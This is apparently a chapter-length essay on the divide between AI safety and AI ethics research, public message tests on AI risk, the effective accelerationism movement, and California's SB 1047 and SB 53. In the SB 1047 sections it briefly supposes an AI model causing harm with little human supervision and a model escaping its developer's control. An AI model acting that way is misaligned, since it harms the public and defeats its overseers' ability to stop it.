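*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the divide. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

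Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between meant mixed. About 45 percent of the papers were pure safety, 46 percent pure ethics and 9.5 percent mixed. They scored authors by combining their papers, and included only the 4,564 authors with at least two. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one camp.

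The 83.1 percent figure does not describe the whole field, because 51 percent of those 4,564 authors worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' collaborations stayed inside their camp. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration across the divide counts against each camp but only once in the total. The three percentages fit together almost exactly if there are only two groups, so the 83.1 percent seems either to omit the authors who worked on both subjects or to assign each of them to one side. The separation is still real, since random pairing between two groups of these sizes would keep about half of all collaborations inside a camp.

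The other headline finding, that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the camps, is less impressive than it sounds. The detailed results concern authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appear in 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect everyone in such networks. A better sign of distance between the camps is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent with random labels.

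Co-authorship is good evidence of who works together, because writing a paper takes months of shared effort, but it reveals little about why people work apart. Researchers mostly write with colleagues from their own laboratory, and specialists in fairness and interpretability may work apart because their subjects differ, not because they disagree. Co-authorship also misses links between people who read and cite each other's work, sign the same letter or lobby for the same bill. The sample leaves out forum posts and preprints, where much safety research appears, and includes no campaigners. The main results pool six years, so they cannot show whether the letters of 2023 widened the gap.

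The label "safety" is also broad. Silva and Oduro point out that Roytburg and Miller's definition includes work on robustness and explainability, which may have nothing to do with extinction. Using a narrower definition and 69,290 papers from ten conferences, they found that safety grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent, while the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Safety did not shrink ethics research as a whole, which counts against the strongest form of the distraction charge. But ethics might have grown faster without a rival for students and grants, and its share at the general AI conferences had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025.

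The same study found that only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, which usually place research on social bias under ethics. Just 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about deception by AI, biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, or controlling AI systems that might resist control. Most dealt with interpretability, attacks on models and training methods, so the public argument over extinction poorly reflects what safety researchers usually publish.

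### Which messages move people

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction charge on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how serious they would be.

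Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, though this effect mostly disappeared in the third. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because participants who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found nothing similar. In every condition, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

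The experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias, but they are a poor test of the claims about institutions. A senator's staff has limited hours and a foundation has a limited budget, so devoting either to superintelligence can displace other work even if the public's worries stay the same. The participants also read the headlines only once, whereas the critics fear years of coverage.

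Warnings of extinction have done badly at persuading people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, reports a message test with 1,063 people in which threats to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper argues that campaigns about everyday concerns such as jobs and children would make AI matter more in politics and create demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers.

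Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reached a similar result with a stricter design. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, outlined experiments in Britain and the United States. In March 2026 it reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then answered questions on their willingness to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

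The index seems to rank the harms against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. Signing a petition is also much easier than attending meetings for a year. Still, the results for extinction were similar in both studies, perhaps because a resident can object to a data centre at a planning hearing but has no obvious way to stop a superintelligence. Jobs came near the top in one study and in the middle in the other. People may worry about losing work without thinking that a petition would help.

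None of this makes the extinction statement a mistake, because it was aimed at experts and officials, not the general public. They respond to the judgement of other experts, and several hundred eminent signatories gave them a reason to take the subject seriously. Biden's executive order exposed the weakness of this approach, which is a lack of voters to defend what experts had won. A campaign on jobs or children could supply those voters, but it might win laws on chatbots for teenagers that do nothing about how companies train their most powerful models.

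### A schism, or two communities that were never one?

The safety and ethics communities had separate origins and donors, though some researchers worked on both subjects, and employees concerned about one sometimes protested with those concerned about the other. Neither community broke away from the other, and no organisation split in 2023, although Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism".

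The quarrel is better described as a frame dispute between neighbouring groups, and it had some of the mixed effects that Benford observed in Austin. The letters made it harder for the two sides to lobby together when governments were most open to advice. But each side also ended 2023 with a clearer identity and more funding.

Cooperation has since come mostly through wider coalitions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's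 *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon afterwards, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015.

The statement corrected some faults of the pause letter. It set conditions instead of an arbitrary six-month period, and one condition was public consent, which Gebru and colleagues had wanted for everyone affected by AI. The institute's list of dangers now opened with economic displacement and ended with extinction. The institute was less careful with polling. In its survey, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, and 5 percent supported the existing unregulated race. Tegmark then claimed that 95 percent did not want the race, which counts everyone without an opinion as an opponent. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's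 earlier call.

The prominent signatories came more from AI research, religion, entertainment and national security than from the AI ethics community. In January 2026, the institute brought together a coalition in New Orleans that came closer to the ethics side. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen among the coalition's supporters. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped lead the Google walkout, endorsed the coalition's declaration alongside Bengio, Bannon and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The declaration's 33 principles include labels that tell people when they are talking to a machine, protection of children from emotional manipulation, and criminal liability for executives responsible for some serious harms.

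In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the coalition warned of unaccountable power in the hands of a few institutions, one of Gebru and colleagues' main complaints. It also condemned an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Three years earlier, Gebru and colleagues had accused the institute of wanting a future of enhanced posthumans and digital people. The institute had moved a long way towards its critics' view, though Gebru and Bender were not among the endorsers it advertised. The new themes also match the recommendations from the message tests, and the institute planned to spend up to $8 million advertising them in five states.

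Researchers have tried to cooperate on a smaller scale. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both fields, where Roytburg and Miller presented their study in 2026. They proposed tests that would require a model to both resist misuse and treat groups fairly, and conference sessions open only to mixed teams of technical and social scientists. They also observed that the association's call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

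## Effective accelerationism as a countermovement

Some of the loudest opposition to the 2023 open letters, which asked AI companies to slow down, came from supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack"). The movement began in 2022 as a joke among engineers on Twitter. It never had members, a budget or a list of demands, but by the end of 2023 a leading Silicon Valley investor had written a manifesto in its spirit, and the US commerce secretary had warned against it.

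### From late-night talk to a manifesto

Early in the Covid pandemic, a few pseudonymous engineers and physicists began talking on Twitter Spaces, the site's voice chat. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), the transcript of a later conversation, one of them, bayeslord, recalls groups of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. They bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety advocates, whom they compared to hall monitors. A participant called Zesty came up with the name "effective accelerationism" to troll effective altruists. In May 2022 four accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, launched it in a newsletter.

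The word "accelerationism" is older than effective accelerationism (e/acc). In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence with aims of its own, which people could not stop and might not survive. Some left-wing accelerationists wanted to speed capitalism up until it collapsed. The founders of e/acc kept Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" and considered it good.

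Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined one of their conversations in March 2023. He wasn't sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist, but he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and argued that society's main problem since the 1970s had been too little change. On 16 October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which argues that markets and technology together create ever-growing abundance. It claims that slowing AI down causes preventable deaths, and calls those deaths "a form of murder". Its list of enemy ideas includes both existential risk and tech ethics, so it dismisses two communities that were in dispute with each other. Beff Jezos and bayeslord come first on its list of recommended thinkers.

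Forbes revealed on 1 December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon said he had wanted to stay anonymous so that readers would judge his ideas without knowing his status, and had chosen the name to make people think he worked at Amazon. After Forbes named him, he argued for e/acc in public. Fortune (2023) reported that he defended billionaires on Lex Fridman's podcast that month, comparing their wealth to a kind of vote.

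### The argument in its own terms

The fullest early statement of effective accelerationism was *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work. In their account, life is good at capturing free energy, intelligence makes life better at it, and companies and states are larger organisms that compete to do it. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.

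One of the results behind this claim, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, compares a physical process with the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(W/kT)

Here W is the energy the process dissipates, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more energy a process dissipates, the less likely it is to undo itself. But the theorem alone doesn't show which future is most likely, because that also depends on how easily matter can reach each one. The step from physics to ethics is weaker still. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills the body's nutrients to return to the soil. Verdon also argued that a pessimistic culture could hold progress back, but he told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop it, which would leave e/acc with little to do.

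Effective accelerationists conclude that people should help civilisation grow, and Verdon measures growth by the energy a civilisation captures. He prefers this measure to happiness or suffering, which he says physics cannot define objectively. Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos expects intelligence to spread to the stars in non-biological form. Many people who like economic growth would reject that position on biological life.

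A better argument for acceleration, which doesn't rely on thermodynamics, is that delay lets people die. Someone who delays a cure for a disease bears some responsibility for the deaths that follow. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill about eight billion people. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Nick Bostrom included future generations in a 2003 paper on delayed technology, and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. Accelerationists therefore need to show that the risk is tiny, as most of them believe, or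 that waiting would not reduce it.

Their case against regulation draws on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness among its members. Jezos and bayeslord infer that an economy adapts faster when people try many different things, and that regulators suppress this variety because they can only control what they understand. Hsu replied to Verdon that safety advocates would welcome variety as long as someone reduced the risk of the worst outcomes for humans. Verdon answered that great breakthroughs come from the same extremes. That is a fair point about start-ups, since the others carry on when one fails, but it doesn't apply to a failure that kills everyone, because no one would be left to adapt.

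Of e/acc's concerns, critics are most likely to share its fear of concentrated control. Bayeslord traced this fear to Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which argued that if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing this could require intensive surveillance and global government. When Sam Bankman-Fried began to spend his fortune on politics, bayeslord started to think that such a system might come about. Verdon thinks the greatest danger is one company or country having far stronger AI than everyone else. He argues that central control attracts people who want power, and that whoever seized it would control everything, so he wants developers to release models openly.

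But faster development does not by itself spread power. In the 2023 conversation, bayeslord conceded that if models kept improving with more computing power, control would become more centralised for some years. Models did keep improving, and the strongest ones now come from a few large companies. The effective accelerationists' worry about a monopoly was reasonable, but the free market they recommended has not prevented this concentration.

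### A mirror image of effective altruism

The *Notes* and the conversations around them perform all three of Benford and Snow's framing tasks. The problem is a pessimistic culture that lets cautious people take charge, the remedy is to build things and leave markets alone, and the reason to join is that builders matter. Verdon said he wanted to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". That gave e/acc an advantage over the movements it mocked. Dwelling on the danger had weakened disarmament activists' belief that action would help, whereas e/acc offered people something they could do right away, such as leaving a large company to start their own.

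The name made e/acc look like a counterpart to effective altruism, and much of its advice reverses effective altruism's. Effective altruists ask people to give money away, while Jezos called charity a waste and told people to invest in start-ups, as Mother Jones reported. Both movements nevertheless draw on the transhumanist tradition that Gebru and Torres described. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes e/acc as a return to topics once discussed on the Extropian mailing lists, from mind uploading to space settlement. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, treats the two movements as competing ideologies that both draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

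Accelerationists relied heavily on the terms "doomer" and "decel", short for decelerationist, to counter the safety movement's framing. Calling someone a "doomer" dismisses their argument about risk as a mood. "Decel" groups people who want safety tests for the largest models with people who oppose economic growth, and it sounds like "incel". Safety advocates caricatured e/acc in turn. Nadia Asparouhova notes in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) that both Jezos and bayeslord repeatedly endorsed work on aligning AI with human welfare, but objected to letting fear guide technology.

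### Recruiting without organisations

People could join e/acc simply by adding the label to their display names, as Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, did. Studio Dirt quoted a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". The founders published little and kept their writing vague. Bayeslord said they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, and found that being vague also made them hard to attack.

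Verdon treated recruitment as a contest for attention. He told Hsu that few people read nuanced posts, while he could post a hundred short tweets in a day. He also thought Twitter's algorithm rewarded the two extremes of an argument, so he took the position furthest from AI safety and played a character more extreme than himself. Podcasts brought him larger audiences. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, introduced e/acc to listeners as a "cultural counterforce" to people who distrust technology. In November 2023, followers held a party at a San Francisco nightclub, where the musician Grimes performed. That spring, Grimes had warned the founders that they were scaring people at nonprofits into lobbying for regulation.

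McCarthy and Zald's theory doesn't easily explain this kind of growth, because e/acc had almost none of the resources they thought movements needed. It used Twitter's audience and the fame of a few investors. But people can drop the e/acc label as easily as they adopt it, and adopting it doesn't commit them to attending meetings or writing to senators.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown research centre whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of an effective altruist charity. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five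 days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Effective accelerationists presented the episode as an attempt by "decels" to shut down the world's leading AI company. This fit their frame because a few unelected people with ties to effective altruism had taken control of a powerful institution and nearly destroyed it. Journalists who needed a name for the other side used e/acc. Forbes publicly identified Verdon two weeks after the dismissal. The next day Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told a defence conference that the attitude behind "effective acceleration" was too dangerous for AI. The New York Times profiled the movement a week later.

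The story was wrong in important ways. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. Altman was also an odd hero for accelerationists, because he had signed the statement on extinction risk that May and asked the Senate to regulate AI. Nor did the crisis create e/acc's fame, since Business Insider had covered it in July and The Information in October, but it gave people outside the industry an event to associate with the label. The crisis brought e/acc publicity but no organisation, whereas Gebru's dismissal from Google had led to petitions and job refusals within weeks because her supporters had organised before.

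### The three conditions, with dates

Meyer and Staggenborg's three conditions for a countermovement (a successful opponent, threatened interests and political allies) arose at different times.

In May 2022 the AI safety community had money and influence inside AI companies, but the public had barely heard of it. Bankman-Fried's fund was three months old. Only people who were watching closely, as e/acc's founders were, would have seen these as signs of success. The signs became obvious after the pause letter of March 2023, and e/acc spread beyond its original circle over the following months. The research on climate policy suggested that laws provoke more opposition than activists do, but e/acc does not fit that pattern well, because Andreessen's manifesto appeared two weeks before President Biden's executive order on AI. Congress had already held hearings on regulation by then, however.

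Effective accelerationism had its name before its supporters' interests were under threat. In 2022 nobody was close to passing a rule that would have affected the founders. They were talented engineers who complained about status and boredom and felt crushed by the bureaucracy of large companies. After the pause letter, supporters had more at stake. A moratorium would have hurt investors, and restrictions on releasing models would have hurt small developers who relied on open ones. Andreessen's firm had invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones. Verdon had a chip company that depended on demand for AI.

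E/acc gained allies in government last. It had wealthy sympathisers by the spring of 2023, but Raimondo's warning shows how little support it had in the Biden administration. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump. All three conditions were in place only two years after the newsletter. They explain when accelerationism became a political force much better than why a few engineers invented e/acc.

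### Defensive acceleration and other offshoots

The most substantial offshoot came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. On 27 November 2023, days after Altman's return, he published an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed with accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that delay is harmful, but he treated AI as an exception because it could become a new kind of mind that displaces humans. He put the chance of doom at about 10 percent.

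Buterin's alternative, d/acc, is to choose which technologies to speed up. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Vaccines, air filters that stop infections, and secure software make attacks harder without giving anyone control over everyone else. This approach addresses the fear of concentrated power without assuming that markets will develop defences first. Choosing is difficult, however, because many technologies help both attackers and defenders. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair or exploit them.

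In January 2025 Buterin took positions that most accelerationists could not accept. He supported making developers, owners and users of AI liable for harm, and suggested that if this proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This is a stronger measure than the pause the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in 2023. Buterin had given the institute cryptocurrency nominally worth about $665 million in 2021. D/acc is closer to a bridge between accelerationists and AI safety than to a faction of e/acc.

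It isn't a schism either, because e/acc had no organisation that anyone could leave. Other variants multiplied for the same reason. By September 2023 a popular joke was to ask anyone who claimed to be Beff Jezos to name ten e/acc forks.

### Was there ever a movement?

Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, asked on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet in 2026 whether there were many effective accelerationists at all. Grace could think of few prominent ones, and the three or so she had spoken to each had their own unusual views. Some seemed to hope that AI would replace humanity, while others expected it to be too ordinary to be dangerous. Grace suspected that e/acc barely existed and was kept alive by opponents who found it annoying, journalists who needed someone to quote against AI safety, and trolls who enjoyed playing the villain. Grace suggested that the real opposition might be someone like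 an OpenAI employee who has heard of AI risk but never got round to thinking about it.

Grace is an opponent of e/acc, and her impressions come from a handful of conversations. Verdon gave Hsu some contrary evidence, saying that former doomers regularly write to thank him for persuading them to start companies, though he has an obvious reason to remember the grateful ones. Nobody has published a count of people who did anything for e/acc beyond posting. But Verdon's account of inventing a character to win attention supports Grace's suspicion that e/acc was built to provoke.

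E/acc met McCarthy and Zald's definition of a movement, a set of opinions in favour of change, but not Tilly's, because it ran no sustained campaign and never publicly showed how many supporters it had. It also fit poorly with Meyer and Staggenborg's definition of a countermovement, which includes making rival claims on the state. The New Atlantis found in early 2024 that e/acc was clear about what it opposed but had no agenda.

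Another view is that investors used e/acc and then discarded it. A reader replying to Grace called its followers "useful idiots" for venture capitalists. The texts partly support this. In his manifesto, Andreessen adopted the techno-capital machine and the hostility to caution, but he imagined a future of 50 billion people, where Jezos and bayeslord had imagined minds without bodies. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz argued against regulation on behalf of "Little Tech", meaning start-ups. Officials who later favoured light regulation talked about beating China. Each step kept the conclusion that AI should face few restrictions but dropped more of the philosophy, which few voters would have liked.

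But investors had reached that conclusion without e/acc. Andreessen had been urging Americans to build more since 2020, and for a decade economists had blamed the country's troubles on slow progress. E/acc gave investors insulting names for their opponents and showed that engineers would cheer for an argument that might otherwise have sounded like a plea for lower costs.

Verdon told Hsu, "We won, right? At least for now." He says that taking an extreme position shifted the range of respectable opinion and so stopped the United States from over-regulating AI. The experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg count against this kind of radical flank effect, because a radical agenda without radical tactics did not make moderates more popular. Trump's election, the industry's money and rivalry with China are simpler explanations.

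By 2026 Verdon was the only founder with a large public profile. He was still running Extropic and working towards American citizenship. He once wanted no centralisation but now accepts that some is necessary. He thinks governments should set a few broad rules, much as the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate, but he wants no AI regulation until people understand the technology better. He also credits the doomers with starting the current boom by describing human-level AI so vividly that company founders decided to build it.

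In an informal Twitter poll from e/acc's early days, followers split about evenly between left and right, and Verdon said at the time that acceleration had replaced the old culture war. His politics later became more partisan. In a November 2026 post, he accused the Democratic Party of allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

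## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

Until 2024, American accelerationists argued mostly against open letters and an executive order. They had a bill to oppose from February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have made the developers of the largest AI models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophe. It would have been the country's first AI safety law, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower law by Wiener.

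### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to adaptations of those models that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. It did not cover bias, surveillance or lost jobs.

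Developers had duties at each stage:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety plan describing their tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. They could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so.
- From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year.
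- They had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and could not punish staff or contractors who warned the state of danger.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used for training, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. A first penalty could reach about $10 million for the smallest covered model and $100 million for one trained with $1 billion of computing power. The attorney general could also ask a court for an order before any harm occurred. The bill required reasonable care, so a developer that had taken sound precautions had a defence even after a disaster.

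### From introduction to veto

Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they proposed and campaigned for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the centre that published the statement on extinction. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power, and its aims fit the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, began in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms.

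The early version of the bill would have created a state body to oversee developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It met little resistance, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Opposition grew over the summer, and Wiener made concessions. In June he added the $100 million threshold and limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee made further changes, many at Anthropic's request. The committee removed the threat of perjury charges, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, and restricted penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced the planned regulator.

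The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The nine no votes in the Senate were up from one earlier, although the bill had become weaker. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house, and the bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

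Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he promised to work on a law with experts. His objection about size fits badly with the complaint that the bill would crush start-ups, because a law that covered smaller models would have burdened start-ups more.

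### Who took which side

AI companies were divided over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic withheld its support until the August amendments. Its chief executive then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk also backed the bill, which would have covered his company xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it too, some of them disagreeing with their employers.

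Computer scientists were also divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supporting the bill. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li. Li had co-founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which led much of the opposition. Opponents, in turn, accused Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might have gained business from the audit rule. Hendrycks gave up his shares in the company.

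Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling the concerns behind it hypothetical, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Amenta and colleagues found that movements rarely succeed on issues that divide the main parties. The division that hurt this bill was within the Democratic Party, whose national politicians made it politically easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that Democratic legislators had passed.

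Hollywood mostly supported SB 1047, including celebrities such as Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign it. Actors had fought the studios over digital copies of performers in their 2023 strike, but SB 1047 did not address those copies. Newsom had signed two other bills on digital copies twelve days before the veto, so the union already had the protections its members most needed.

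The AI ethics community mostly stayed out of the fight over SB 1047. The bill closest to its concerns was Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination. Bauer-Kahan withdrew it in the week SB 1047 passed, after the Senate had narrowed it to employment. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models where Margaret Mitchell had gone to work after Google, joined the nonprofit Mozilla in raising concerns about SB 1047's effect on open source. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom used some of the ethics community's criteria, such as whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. But AB 2930, which applied similar criteria, had just failed, so neither bill became law.

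### Catastrophe against "little tech"

Supporters of the bill warned of catastrophe and called for corporate accountability. Scientists stressed the first argument, while Economic Security California Action called the veto a defeat for "accountability of Big Tech". Wiener made both arguments, saying that governments had waited too long to regulate earlier technologies and, after the veto, that "massive corporations" needed oversight. The accountability argument could appeal to people who doubted that AI would ever escape control.

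Opponents had more ways to frame the bill. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", which argued that large companies and regulators were both trying to squeeze start-ups. On this view, a safety law helps large companies because they can afford lawyers. The argument let their firm, which managed more than $40 billion, speak for small businesses. Its weakness was that most of the large companies opposed the bill too. Google and Meta might have disliked the cost even if the bill gave them an advantage over smaller rivals, but neither acted as though it wanted that protection.

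Anthropic's support is harder to interpret. The company was much smaller than Google or Meta, so the same duties would have weighed on it more heavily, which counts against the accusation that it wanted to burden its rivals. But it already had a written safety policy, so it would have had less to change.

Opponents also warned that the bill would damage open-source AI, drive companies out of California and help China. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would have put the state's position as the global hub of innovation at risk (CalChamber, 2024).

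### The campaign's claims and the bill's text

Li warned that the shutdown rule would devastate open source, because developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone could switch off. The final text required a company to be able to shut down only its own training runs and the copies it controlled, so Meta would not have needed a way to shut down a model that a student had downloaded.

Open-source developers still had reason to worry, because the duty to prevent critical harm covered copies of a model, including many that other people had modified. Before publishing a model, Meta would have had to consider what strangers could do with it after removing its safeguards. Slogans about a kill switch obscured the main disagreement, which was whether a company that gives away a powerful model should be held responsible for foreseeable misuse of it.

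The claim about start-ups was mostly wrong. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing power threshold for models covered by the bill, but the minimum costs of $100 million for training and $10 million for adaptation would have stayed, adjusted only for inflation. Start-ups could have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped releasing free models.

Some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison. This had some basis in the early bill's perjury provision, but the final text provided only for civil penalties. Opponents who warned that companies would leave California overlooked that the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based.

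Supporters oversold the bill too. The shutdown duty would not have covered a stolen or escaped model, the case that frightened people most, because the model would be outside its developer's control. The state also could not have shut down a model itself. Each company would have written its own conditions for a shutdown, although the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene.

### What came back

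After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, including Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener meanwhile introduced a successor bill, SB 53, which at first mainly protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute. In July 2025, after the experts had recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

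The bill would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill. A Meta spokesman called it a step in the right direction, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. OpenAI still objected to state-by-state rules.

Late amendments weakened it further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed the definition of some reportable incidents to require actual harm. The Assembly passed the bill with 59 votes in favour, 11 more than SB 1047 had received. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as in 2024, so the decisive change was the governor's position.

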